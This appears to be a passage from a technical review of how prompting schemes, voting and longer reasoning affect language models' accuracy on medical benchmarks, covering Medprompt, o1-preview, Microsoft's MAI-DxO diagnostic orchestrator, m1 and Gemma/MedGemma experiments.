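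Voting helps only on questions that the model usually gets right. If a model is right in 70% of its runs and the runs are independent, at least three runs out of five will be right 84% of the time. If it is right in only 40%, this falls to 32%. In practice the gain is smaller, because runs of the same model often make the same errors.

Nori and colleagues measured each component's contribution on MedQA by adding the components one at a time. Worked examples added 2.2 percentage points, chains of thought added 3.4, and shuffling with voting added 2.2. These figures depend on the order in which the components were added, because their effects overlap. Averaging each component's contribution over every possible order (its Shapley value) would be fairer, but the number of combinations to test doubles with each extra component. Using 20 examples and 11 votes instead of five of each raised the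 score by only another 0.4 points, to 90.6%.

With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 also scored higher using its own explanations (86.9%) than using those clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2 (83.8%). GPT-4's explanations were longer and went in smaller steps, which may explain the difference.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, five plain examples | GPT-4 with Medprompt | Med-PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
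| MedQA | 81.4 | 90.2 | 86.5 |
| MedMCQA | 72.4 | 79.1 | 72.3 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| Clinical knowledge | 86.4 | 95.8 | 88.7 |
| Professional medicine | 93.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| College medicine | 76.9 | 89.0 | 83.2 |

GPT-4 with Medprompt got 9.8% of MedQA questions wrong, compared with 13.5% for Med-PaLM 2, a 27% reduction in errors. It needed five model calls per question, while some of Med-PaLM 2's answers took 44. Google had also reported Med-PaLM 2's best result from several prompting methods on each benchmark, while GPT-4 used the same method on all of them.

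The comparison shows that a well-prompted general model could beat a medical one. It doesn't show that prompting is better than medical training, because the two systems have different base models and Med-PaLM 2 also used elaborate prompts. The first two columns are better evidence on prompting because they cover only GPT-4. The gain on MedQA is 8.8 points.

Developers who refine prompts intensively can end up with a method that works only on the questions they have looked at. Nori and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside a fifth of each benchmark until the end. GPT-4 scored 91.3% on average on these unseen questions and 90.6% on the rest. Nothing in the method is specific to medicine. It added 7.1 points over a plain prompt without examples on the medical benchmarks, and 7.3 on exams in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing.

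Medprompt needs a set of solved questions and a short list of options to vote on, and a hospital that wants a discharge summary has neither. Nori and colleagues suggested that for open-ended questions a program could pick the generated answer closest in meaning to all the others, but they did not test this.

*OpenMedLM* (Maharjan and colleagues, 2024) applied the same techniques to open models.
Worked examples, chains of thought and voting together brought the general model Yi 34B to 72.6% on MedQA, 2.4 points above Meditron-70B, which had undergone expensive medical training and had been the best open model on this test. The two models again have different base models, and Meditron-70B was a weak representative of medical fine-tuning, since it did no better than its own base model in Jeong and colleagues' tests.

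### The same method on a reasoning model

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The model already reasons at length before answering, so it was unclear whether Medprompt would still improve its answers. Microsoft's group examined this question in *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024).

With a plain prompt and no examples, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, 5.8 points more than GPT-4 with the full Medprompt method. It also scored higher on most of the other benchmarks, though GPT-4 with Medprompt did better on clinical knowledge (95.8% versus 93.6%).

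To reduce the chance that o1-preview had seen the questions before, Nori and colleagues also used 275 questions from Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, which took place after the model's training data ended. o1-preview scored 98.2% on the questions in Japanese. GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.7% with Medprompt, and the newer GPT-4o matched that score with a plain prompt.

They then tested Medprompt's components separately on o1-preview, running each test three times because the model's answers vary:

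| Component | Effect on o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Five worked examples | Clearly lower score on MedQA, and slightly harmful on average elsewhere |
| A more detailed description of the task | Marginal gain |
| Shuffling options and voting | Gain on every benchmark |

The worked examples may have confused o1-preview, and OpenAI warned in its guidance that too much added material can lower performance. Another likely reason is that o1-preview had little to gain from the examples. They had shown GPT-4 how to reason through a question step by step, which o1-preview had learned to do in training.

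Voting remained useful because it addresses a different problem, the random variation between runs, but it is expensive. Answering the whole MedQA test set with GPT-4o and worked examples cost about $5 and reached about 88% accuracy. GPT-4o with Medprompt reached 92% for about $50, and o1-preview with five votes reached 96% for about $500. A single run of o1-preview scored about the same as the vote on this test, which left little room for improvement. Some MedQA questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys, so a perfect score would not mean much.

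These models and the Medprompt method are all obsolete, but the study is still a useful warning that a prompting technique can improve one model's performance and reduce its successor's.

### Clinical decisions in sequence

Exam questions have one best answer, but a doctor's work on a case involves several different decisions. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested whether Medprompt helps with each of them. They divided 36 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, into up to five tasks each: listing possible diagnoses, choosing immediate steps, choosing diagnostic tests, naming the final diagnosis and recommending treatment. At every stage the model received the correct answers to the earlier ones, so an early mistake could not affect later answers.

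The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's long reasoning switched off. With plain prompts, all three were almost perfect at the final diagnosis, which is unsurprising since they had the test results by then. They did worst at choosing tests, where Medprompt helped most. It raised GPT-4o's score from 30.8% to 50.7%, Llama's by 17.9 points and Gemini's by 13.5.

On other tasks the effects were mixed and often negative. GPT-4o's score for listing possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%. Gemini also got worse at this task, and Llama got worse at recommending treatment. Chai and Zomorrodi suggest two explanations, though their experiment cannot confirm either. Long prompts with several examples may draw a model's attention away from the patient at hand, and an imposed structure may interfere with reasoning that already works.

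Choosing the most similar examples was not reliably better than choosing examples at random. The program had only about ten examples to choose from, about 30% of the cases, so even the most similar one may have had little in common with the new case. By comparison, MedQA's training set has more than 10,000. This result is therefore not much evidence against selecting examples by similarity when many are available.

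The study is small, and few of the differences were statistically significant. The smallest task had only ten cases before any exclusions. The main score also counts how many of the correct options a model selected, so a model can raise it by selecting more options. Chai and Zomorrodi report precision and F1 separately for this reason. The large gains in choosing tests appeared in all three models, which makes them more believable than any single figure. It is unknown whether a current reasoning model would show the same gains.

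### Prompts for very small models

Small models have more to gain from instructions on how to reason, since many do not reason well unprompted. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 1.5B to 3.8B parameters on deciding whether part of a clinical trial report supports or contradicts a statement.

Checking some of the statements requires both arithmetic and outside knowledge. In one example, a trial gives one group 0.04 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight and another group 0.01 mg per kilogram, and the statement is that everyone in the first group receives a higher dose than anyone in the second. The report does not list the patients' weights, so the model has to assume a plausible range, perhaps 40 to 150 kg, and compare the extremes. The lightest patient on the higher rate would get 1.6 mg and the heaviest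 on the lower rate 1.5 mg, so the statement holds.

Jullien and colleagues compared a plain prompt with four structured prompts. One asked for an ordinary chain of thought. Another had the model draft an answer, criticise it and revise it. A third had it alternate reasoning with named actions such as looking something up, and the last had it translate the problem into symbols before solving it. With plain prompts, the small models had an average F1 of 0.535, compared with 0.643 for GPT-4o mini. The chain-of-thought and named-action prompts did best on average, with gains of up to 14 points over the best plain result. The more demanding formats did worse, probably because small models have difficulty following them.

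They also fine-tuned each model lightly on 500 solutions worked by GPT-4o mini for each kind of prompt. This added 8 to 12 points of F1 with every structured prompt and raised the share of validly formatted answers above 97%, so part of the gain may come from better formatting. The best small model scored 7.1% below GPT-4o mini. The training also improved scores on two other clinical datasets in three-quarters of the model and prompt combinations.

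The study's best-known figure is that prompt type explains 44% of the variance in scores. The figure is a partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{prompt}}}{SS_{\text{prompt}}+SS_{\text{residual}}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variation in scores associated with prompt type, and $SS_{\text{residual}}$ is the variation that remains after accounting for prompt, model and fine-tuning. By the same measure, the choice of model explains 51% and fine-tuning 36%. Each denominator excludes the variation due to the other two factors, so the three figures add up to more than 100%. If the effects add together, prompt type accounts for about 23% of all the variation, the model for 31% and fine-tuning for 17%.

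Prompting therefore mattered about as much as the choice among these four small models, and somewhat more than light fine-tuning. This is limited evidence about the effect of model size, because adding a frontier model would increase the variation between models and probably shrink the share due to prompts. In this comparison, fine-tuning helped only with the structured prompts.

A prompt can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. With the prompt for drafting and revising, GPT-4o mini found 89% of the positive cases, but only 65% of its positive answers were correct. With the symbolic prompt, it found 73%, and 83% of its positive answers were correct. A team that screens patients for a trial might prefer the drafting and revising prompt because it would miss fewer of them, even if staff have to reject more false matches.

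### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

The strongest case for elaborate prompting comes from the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which asks questions and orders tests before it makes a diagnosis. Nori, Daswani and colleagues built it at Microsoft and describe it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025).

They tested it on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2017 and 2025. The diagnosing system sees two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another language model holds the full case and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. If the published case lacks a test result, this model invents one consistent with the case, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies found eight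 potential problems and no leaked diagnosis.

A model judge scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct. The program also adds up costs, using $300 for each visit and a large American health system's prices for tests.

In MAI-DxO a single language model plays five doctors:

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, with probabilities |
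| Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests per round that best separate those diagnoses |
| Challenger | Looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis |
| Stewardship | Proposes cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests of little value |
| Checklist | Checks that test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent |

In each round, the roles debate and agree on one action: asking the patient a question, ordering tests or, if they are confident enough, giving the diagnosis. The Test-Chooser role is meant to keep the model from ordering tests that don't help distinguish between the possible diseases. Suppose two diseases each have a probability of 0.5. If a test is positive in 90% of patients with one disease and 10% of patients with the other, either result raises one probability to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.1. A test that is positive in 60% of both groups leaves both probabilities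 at 0.5, even if it seems reasonable to order.

One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used alone, proposed a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In MAI-DxO, the same model included poisons available in a hospital among the possible causes, generated a question about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the answer with a targeted test, at a total cost of $795.

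| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 21 physicians (56 of the cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |

For o3, the standard version without a budget solved about ten more of the 304 cases, which could be due to chance. The 40% saving in test costs and the accuracy gain from combining several panels were both statistically significant. Running the model costs about 15 cents per case, which is negligible compared with the cost of the tests.

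The MAI-DxO orchestrator raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, although Nori and colleagues had developed it mainly with GPT-4.1. It helped weaker models more than stronger ones. The gains held on the 56 newest cases, which the developers had not used while designing it. But with plain prompts, o3 was 29 points more accurate than GPT-4o, so the choice of model mattered more than the orchestrator did on average.

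It is hard to tell how much of MAI-DxO's saving depends on its five roles and debate, because the plain prompt did not mention cost. Its instructions were to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, while MAI-DxO had a role devoted to saving money. A fairer control would be o3 with the plain prompt plus one sentence asking it to avoid unnecessary spending.

The comparison with physicians is the weakest part of the study. Of the 21 physicians, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and in practice they would have referred many of these patients to specialists. They could not use search engines, reference works or language models, partly because the published cases are online. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, and the best physician solved 41%. The journal also chooses its cases for their difficulty, and none of the patients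 was healthy, so the test cannot measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people.

*Science* published the study on 22 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. This advantage is smaller than the fourfold one in the 2025 version, largely because the comparison was fairer. The system solved 83% of the cases, while physicians solved 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet search (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, in Korean). Specialists still did not take part.

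The new version also includes emergency department cases, which are closer to everyday hospital work. The system solved 80% of them, compared with 47% for physicians. However, Begeek's *DxO* (2026) describes the orchestrator's own contribution in emergencies as limited. These tests were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not establish any effect on patients' health.

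The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Сизов (2026) writes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian report on the study, that much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models and that the orchestrator adds to it. This matches the earlier results for GPT-4o and o3.

Strong models can still pursue the wrong diagnosis. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells a case from the paper about a patient with months of repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. On its own, GPT-5 pursued nerve disease and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. Inside MAI-DxO, the same model linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet almost without fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy. The case illustrates how the roles can help, but the researchers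 selected it, so it doesn't show how often they do.

### When prompts still matter

Worked examples hurt o1-preview's performance on MedQA but helped almost every model on the clinical texts in BRIDGE, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The most likely explanation is the difference in format. Recent models have all been trained on many multiple-choice questions, so five more add little. A hospital's labels and forms are often new to a model, and a short example can show what a long instruction would leave unclear. Examples are therefore worth trying on an unusual task, even with a strong model.

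Instructions to reason are most useful for small models that have not learned to reason in training, but even for these models the benefit depends on the task. Chain-of-thought prompts rarely helped in BRIDGE, where many tasks consist of finding or labelling something in a note. The same kind of prompt helped a good deal with Jullien and colleagues' statements about clinical trials, which need several steps of inference.

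With strong models, elaborate prompting schemes are most promising for tasks that take several steps. In both Chai and Zomorrodi's study and Microsoft's, the clearest benefits were in choosing tests. To choose a test, a model has to work out which missing fact would change the diagnosis, whereas a model given the whole case only has to explain the facts. Separate roles and explicit lists of hypotheses can help it choose more consistently. OpenAI's reasoning models gained the least accuracy from MAI-DxO, so part of this advantage may also disappear as developers [train models to reason](#) better.

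Prompts are much cheaper to change than parameters, but they need to be retested whenever the model changes. A hospital that upgrades its model should test the new one with both a plain prompt and the old elaborate one, since the old prompt may now be adding expense and reducing accuracy.

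## Longer reasoning at the time of answering

A model can use extra computation on one longer chain of thought, or on several separate chains followed by a vote on their answers. Each step in a long chain can build on earlier ones, so the model may replace its first idea if it conflicts with a laboratory result. Separate chains cannot correct each other, and voting cancels out only their random errors. One long chain takes longer to finish than several chains run in parallel, because the model generates its tokens one after another.

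Many developers now let users adjust how much a model reasons. For example, *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports that increasing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 raises its average score on eight general reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using about 2.5 times as many tokens.

### Telling a model to reason and training it to

A general model told to think step by step usually writes a few hundred tokens of explanation, similar to those in its training data, and then answers. Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers makes the model check results and abandon failing ideas more often, because reasoning that includes these steps is more likely to reach the right answer. A reward based only on correctness does not discourage long reasoning.

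Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026), in *MedPsy*, added a penalty for length. Their models earn 1 point for a correct answer with reasoning, 0.5 for a correct answer without it, and 0.1 for a wrong answer with reasoning. For an answer of *L* tokens the program then subtracts

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{L-2048}{4096-2048}\right)$$

A correct, reasoned answer therefore scores 1 point up to 2,048 tokens, 0.5 at 3,072 and 0 at 4,096. The resulting 4B model wrote answers 3.2 times shorter than those of its base model, Qwen3 4B, and matched MedGemma 27B on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. This shows that a model can become more accurate while writing less, but reasoning explains only part of the result, because the training also included many synthetic medical questions with answers from a 235B medical model.

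### What the extra tokens cost

For every token it generates, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Generating *T* tokens with *N* parameters therefore takes about

$$C\approx 2NT$$

operations. A 4B model that writes 1,000 tokens needs 2 × 4 billion × 1,000, or 8 trillion. A 27B model that writes 150 tokens needs 8.1 trillion. For the same computation, a hospital can have a page of reasoning from the small model or a short paragraph from the large one.

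For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* is the number in use. The formula also leaves out reading the prompt, which takes about 2*N* operations per token as well. If both models first read a hospital note of 2,000 tokens, the totals become 24 trillion operations for the 4B model and 116 trillion for the 27B model, and the 4B model could write about 12,500 tokens before it used as much computation as the 27B model. Long records therefore favour small models that reason at length. Even when computation is equal, though, 1,000 tokens written in sequence can take longer to arrive than 150 from a larger model.

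Longer reasoning may not be equivalent to a larger model, even though *N* and *T* enter the formula in the same way, because parameters store facts and extra tokens only help the model use them. If this is right, longer reasoning should substitute for a larger model on problems that need several steps from familiar facts, but not on problems that require a fact the model lacks.

### m1 and the limit of about 4,000 tokens

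Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, tested longer reasoning on medical questions. They began with 196,000 questions from public datasets and dropped those that Qwen2.5 could already answer at 7B or 32B. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a chain of thought for each of the rest, and they kept the 23,000 chains that ended in the right answer. They then trained Qwen2.5 models on these chains with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. The table gives average percentage accuracy across ten sets of exam-style questions.

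| Model | Plain prompt | Told to think step by step | Trained on 1,000 chains | Trained on 23,000 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.3 | 53.4 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 60.7 | 61.0 | 68.2 | Not trained |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.1 | 61.2 | Not trained | Not trained |

Telling a model to think step by step added 0.3 to 2.1 points. Training on only 1,000 reasoning chains added 6.5 points at 7B and 7.6 at 32B. With 23,000 chains, the 7B model matched a general model ten times its size, so reasoning can compensate for a large difference in size. The 32B model gained just as much from the same training, so developers can expect the benefits of a larger model and this training to add up. Some of the gain may come from ordinary medical fine-tuning, because the chains also contain medical facts.

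Varying how long an already trained model may reason better isolates the effect of longer reasoning. When Huang and colleagues raised this limit, accuracy rose until about 4,000 tokens. They report in their results that accuracy then levelled off, but warn in their summary that it may decline, so the safest reading is that longer reasoning stopped helping.

The researchers also tried making the models reason for longer than they otherwise would. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the program replaced it with the word "Wait", so the model carried on. In mathematics this often leads a model to catch its own mistakes, but in medicine it brought little improvement and sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones. In one question, about a girl with Turner syndrome whose kidneys had fused at their lower ends, the model had to name the artery that stops such kidneys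 from rising to their normal place. It correctly chose the inferior mesenteric artery, but when forced to continue reasoning, it stated some false anatomy and changed its answer.

Another question required the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery branches from the internal carotid system. The 7B model trained on 1,000 chains lacked this fact and answered incorrectly, although it reasoned the longest. The 7B model trained on 23,000 chains and the 32B model both had the fact and answered correctly after brief reasoning. A mathematical error usually produces a contradiction that a further check can find, but a factual error about an artery may be consistent with everything else the model has learned.

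Results on general tests are similar. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. On simple mathematics, reasoning mainly helped models below 4B to 8B parameters. It added almost nothing to factual recall, however hard the questions were. In Medmarks, too, the larger gpt-oss model at low reasoning effort beat the smaller one at high effort.

### Which method suits which task

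Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these methods across many more models in *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies*. They tested general and medical text models from 3B to 120B parameters, some trained to reason and some not, on about 5,600 questions. They also gave 7,000 questions with images to models that read both images and text. All the models were open, so the results do not cover proprietary frontier models.

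The main experiment tested limits on answer length of up to 8,192 tokens. A model that reached the limit had to answer at once. Models without reasoning training, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, stopped after 500 to 1,000 tokens even when the limit was higher, and their accuracy soon levelled off. Reasoning models wrote more when the limit was raised, but this hardly improved their accuracy on PubMedQA, the easiest test. Their accuracy improved on harder questions, generally more so in bigger models. The gpt-oss models adjusted the length of their answers by themselves, writing little on easy questions and much more on specialist ones.

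The type of training did not predict these gains well. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model whose training included reinforcement learning, wrote short chains and gained little from a higher limit. m1 was trained only to imitate examples, yet it gained a lot, and its 32B version outperformed larger models on the specialist questions of MedXpertQA. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to the example chains, which came from GPT-4o for HuatuoGPT-o1 and from DeepSeek-R1 for m1. They also found that small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did worse than other general models of their size, and they suspect this is because those models had no reinforcement learning. That explanation does not fit m1 well, since it also had no reinforcement learning.

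They then compared one chain with several, using the 7B versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 and m1. For a single extended chain, the model wrote 512 tokens, received the word "wait", and revised its answer, over and over. For several chains, the program counted votes but favoured short answers. If $n_a$ chains reached answer *a* and their average length was $\bar{L}_a$, the answer's score was

$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{n_a}{\log \bar{L}_a}$$

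Suppose three chains averaging 400 tokens end with the answer chlamydia and three averaging 1,600 end with syphilis. With natural logarithms, the scores are 0.50 and 0.41, so chlamydia is selected. A fourth vote for syphilis would raise its score to 0.54 and reverse the result, so in a case like this length decides the answer only when the votes are tied.

| Test | Questions | Difficulty | Best method for HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | Best method for m1 7B |
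|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 500 | Easy | Several chains | Several chains |
| MedQA and MedBullets | 1,581 | Intermediate | Several chains | Equal mix of chains and revisions |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | Difficult | Little difference | Repeated revision |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | 1,047 | Difficult | One long, uninterrupted chain | One long, uninterrupted chain |

On PubMedQA, accuracy fell as the number of revisions rose. With m1, the right answer appeared in at least one draft more and more often, but the model increasingly replaced it with a wrong one. As with Medprompt, voting works best on questions that the model usually gets right. Interrupting a calculation may have done harm because each step must follow from the last. Running several chains also took much less time than repeated revision, which is an advantage in an emergency department. These results come from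 only two models, both with 7B parameters, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones.

Allowing more tokens did little for most models on image questions. MedGemma 27B improved with a higher token limit on difficult image questions, but MedGemma 4B did not. The 72B reasoning model QVQ sometimes replied that it could not see the image, and it scored higher on the harder of the two image tests, apparently because the text of those questions contained more clues. If a model has misread a scan, further reasoning starts from the same misreading. *Think More or Look Again?* (2026) therefore tested whether models should use extra computation to look at the images again. This improved results substantially in some set-ups on brain, prostate and liver scans, but the outcome depended on the model, the task and the order of the images.

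Calculation was another weak point. The medical models generally did better than general models on medical questions, except for the recent Qwen3 and gpt-oss models. But they generally did worse on the calculations in MedCalc-Bench. Oh and colleagues think medical training concentrates on clinical knowledge and neglects numerical procedure. Reasoning for longer still helped with the calculations.

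### When a user cites a wrong expert

Oh and colleagues also added a misleading comment to the prompt, which presented a wrong answer as another physician's opinion. GPT-4o chose the most plausible wrong option for the comment, and the physician was described as either a novice or an expert, and as either unsure or confident. Both 7B models became less accurate, and the physician's stated expertise had a particularly strong influence.

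More computation helped both models recover. m1 did best with a higher limit on the length of a single reasoning chain, and HuatuoGPT-o1 with a mixture of revisions and votes. On MedQA, both could return to roughly the accuracy they had without the comment, but a large gap remained on MedXpertQA. A model that is unsure of an answer has little basis for rejecting what a confident colleague says, and longer reasoning does not supply the missing knowledge.

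Oh and colleagues describe this as a vulnerability to clinical authority. However, giving weight to an expert's opinion is often sensible, and every comment in this test was wrong. A fairer measure would mix correct and incorrect comments and test whether the models can tell them apart. Either way, a doctor who wants an independent second opinion should leave the first one out of the prompt.

### Habits, self-knowledge and very hard questions

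*Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) tested 77 models on three benchmarks that are difficult in different ways. MedAgentsBench has 862 questions that fewer than half of earlier systems answered correctly. MedARC-QA has 100 questions in which a familiar pattern suggests the wrong answer. MetaMedQA tests whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, for instance when a question is about something fictional or lacks essential information.

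A familiar pattern can lead to the wrong answer, as in the case of a young man whose lips and tongue swell after a football hits him in the face. He has had similar episodes before. Llama 3.3 70B chose epinephrine, the usual treatment for a severe allergic reaction. But he has no rash or wheezing, and repeated swelling after minor injuries suggests an inherited disorder, for which the best option listed was fresh frozen plasma.

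The table shows the percentage of correct answers with a plain prompt.

| Model | Hard MedQA questions | Misleading patterns (MedARC-QA) | Self-knowledge (MetaMedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.0 | 23.0 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0 | 7.3 | 14.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 18.3 | 22.0 | 18.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | 46.0 | 37.0 | 39.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19.0 | 24.0 | 16.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 32.7 | 36.0 | 28.7 |
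| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 21.0 | 52.7 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 30.3 | 45.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 |
| o3 | 78.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 |

Small models did badly even after medical and reasoning training. HuatuoGPT-o1 scored at or below chance at 7B and far better at 72B, so this training helped the large model much more. Size alone did not raise scores on the hard MedQA questions, where Gemma 3 27B scored 19.0% and Gemma 3 4B scored 26.7%. At 27B, medical training raised all three scores by at least 12 points.

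Scores below chance partly result from how the benchmark's creators chose the questions. If they keep the questions that mislead most systems, a similar system will tend to choose the same wrong options and score worse than random guessing. The scores therefore do not measure accuracy on ordinary medical questions.

Turning reasoning on raised the self-knowledge scores of all seven Qwen3 models (0.6B to 32B) but lowered all seven scores on MedARC-QA. Merenda and colleagues do not discuss this contrast. Perhaps a longer chain of reasoning gives the models more chances to arrive at the familiar answer. The drop cannot be common to all reasoning models, because o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest MedARC-QA scores.

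More elaborate prompts had inconsistent effects. On the hard MedQA questions, a simulated discussion among several specialists raised Qwen3 32B's score from 30.3% to 43.7% with reasoning on, but cut MedGemma 27B's from 32.7% to 7.7%. This low score suggests that many of MedGemma's answers were unusable as well as wrong. Merenda and colleagues conclude that small models struggle even with advanced prompts, but they compared prompts on only one model under 10B parameters, MiMo 7B.

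They also sorted 150 questions by whether they required forming a hypothesis from findings, working out what a hypothesis implies, or drawing a general rule from observations. They found that every model struggled to draw general rules, and regard this as an intrinsic limitation. But all 50 questions of that type came from PubMedQA, where even o3 scored below chance on the hard selection, so the dataset could explain the poor results as easily as the type of reasoning.

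### Why wrong answers are longer

Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, gave DeepSeek-R1 100 MedQA questions and found that longer reasoning was more likely to end in an error. They suggest treating answers with fewer than 5,000 characters of reasoning as more trustworthy. Question difficulty alone can produce both longer reasoning and more errors, so the finding does not show that long reasoning causes mistakes.

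Suppose a model answers 80 easy questions with 400 tokens each and gets 95% right, and 20 hard ones with 2,000 tokens each and gets half right. Its correct answers average about 590 tokens and its wrong ones about 1,540, even though length had no effect on any answer, because hard questions led to both longer reasoning and more errors. Cutting every chain off at 1,000 tokens would probably make the model miss some of the hard questions it now gets right. Medmarks supports this explanation, since the gpt-oss models' wrong answers were longer but more reasoning effort raised their scores. Length can still be a useful warning that a question was hard, though DeepSeek-R1's seven errors are too few to set a threshold.

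Problem difficulty only partly explains why longer reasoning is more often wrong. *ShorterBetter* (2025) had two small reasoning models answer each of 150 mathematics problems ten times and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. Wrong answers were on average more than 5,500 tokens longer than right answers to the same problem. This does not prove that length causes errors, because a model that has already made a mistake may keep reasoning when it can't find an answer that fits. A better test is to stop a single chain of reasoning at several points and make the model answer each time. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) recommends this method and finds that ordinary plots of accuracy against length mostly reflect which chains end up in which length group.

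To show that extra reasoning does harm, a study has to give a model the same question with and without it. The "Wait" experiments did this. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) did too, using the clinical texts of BRIDGE to compare a prompt for the answer alone with one that also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Asking for reasoning lowered the scores of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o's score fell by 3.5 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 2.1, and the scores of weaker models generally fell more.

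For four models, they grouped the texts by reasoning length and compared both prompts on identical texts within each group. The loss grew from about 5% for GPT-4o's shortest chains to about 15% for its longest. Because the texts were identical, their difficulty cannot explain the loss itself, but it may explain part of the growth if hard texts both lengthen the chain and make reasoning less reliable. The loss was smaller when the chain kept to the medical terms in the note. When the note already contains the answer, each additional sentence of reasoning gives the model another chance to depart from it. The experiment in the next section measures a similar loss when a model receives a source text and must reflect before answering.

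## One experiment that varies size, medical training and prompting together

In September 2026, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula published the closest thing so far to a direct comparison of size, medical training and prompting. They tested the general-purpose Gemma 3 at 1B, 4B and 27B parameters and its medical version, MedGemma, at 4B and 27B. All five models answered the same questions under the same eight prompt settings, so the effect of changing one factor can be measured as the difference between two scores.

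### How the forced reflection works

Three of the prompting methods are familiar: a direct answer, a chain of thought, and self-consistency with a vote among five chains. The fourth sets a minimum length for the reasoning, where earlier experiments mostly set a maximum:

1. The program asks for a chain of thought and an answer.
2. If the reasoning reaches the minimum length, the answer stands.
3. If it is too short, the program sends the question again with all the reasoning so far and tells the model to continue reflecting.
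4. This repeats until the combined reasoning is long enough. The answer in the last response is the one that counts.

Suppose the minimum is 512 tokens and the model uses 150 to explain why a man with painful urination has chlamydia. The model is then prompted to verify its logic and consider diagnoses it may have overlooked. If each response is 150 tokens, the fourth brings the total to 600, past the minimum. If the model has switched its diagnosis to syphilis by then, that is its final answer.

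The method adapts the "Wait" trick that Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *s1*, where it raised a 32B model's score on competition mathematics problems from 50% to 57%. Huang and colleagues later tried the trick in medicine with little success. The trick requires token-by-token control over the model's output, whereas the new method needs only ordinary prompts and so works with models that run on their makers' servers.

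Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula tried minimum lengths of 128, 256, 512, 768 and 1,024 tokens. They estimated length by counting words, so the true token counts were probably somewhat higher. Gemma 1B needed an average of 6.9 rounds to reach 1,024 tokens, and MedGemma 27B needed 4.1.

### Exam questions without documents

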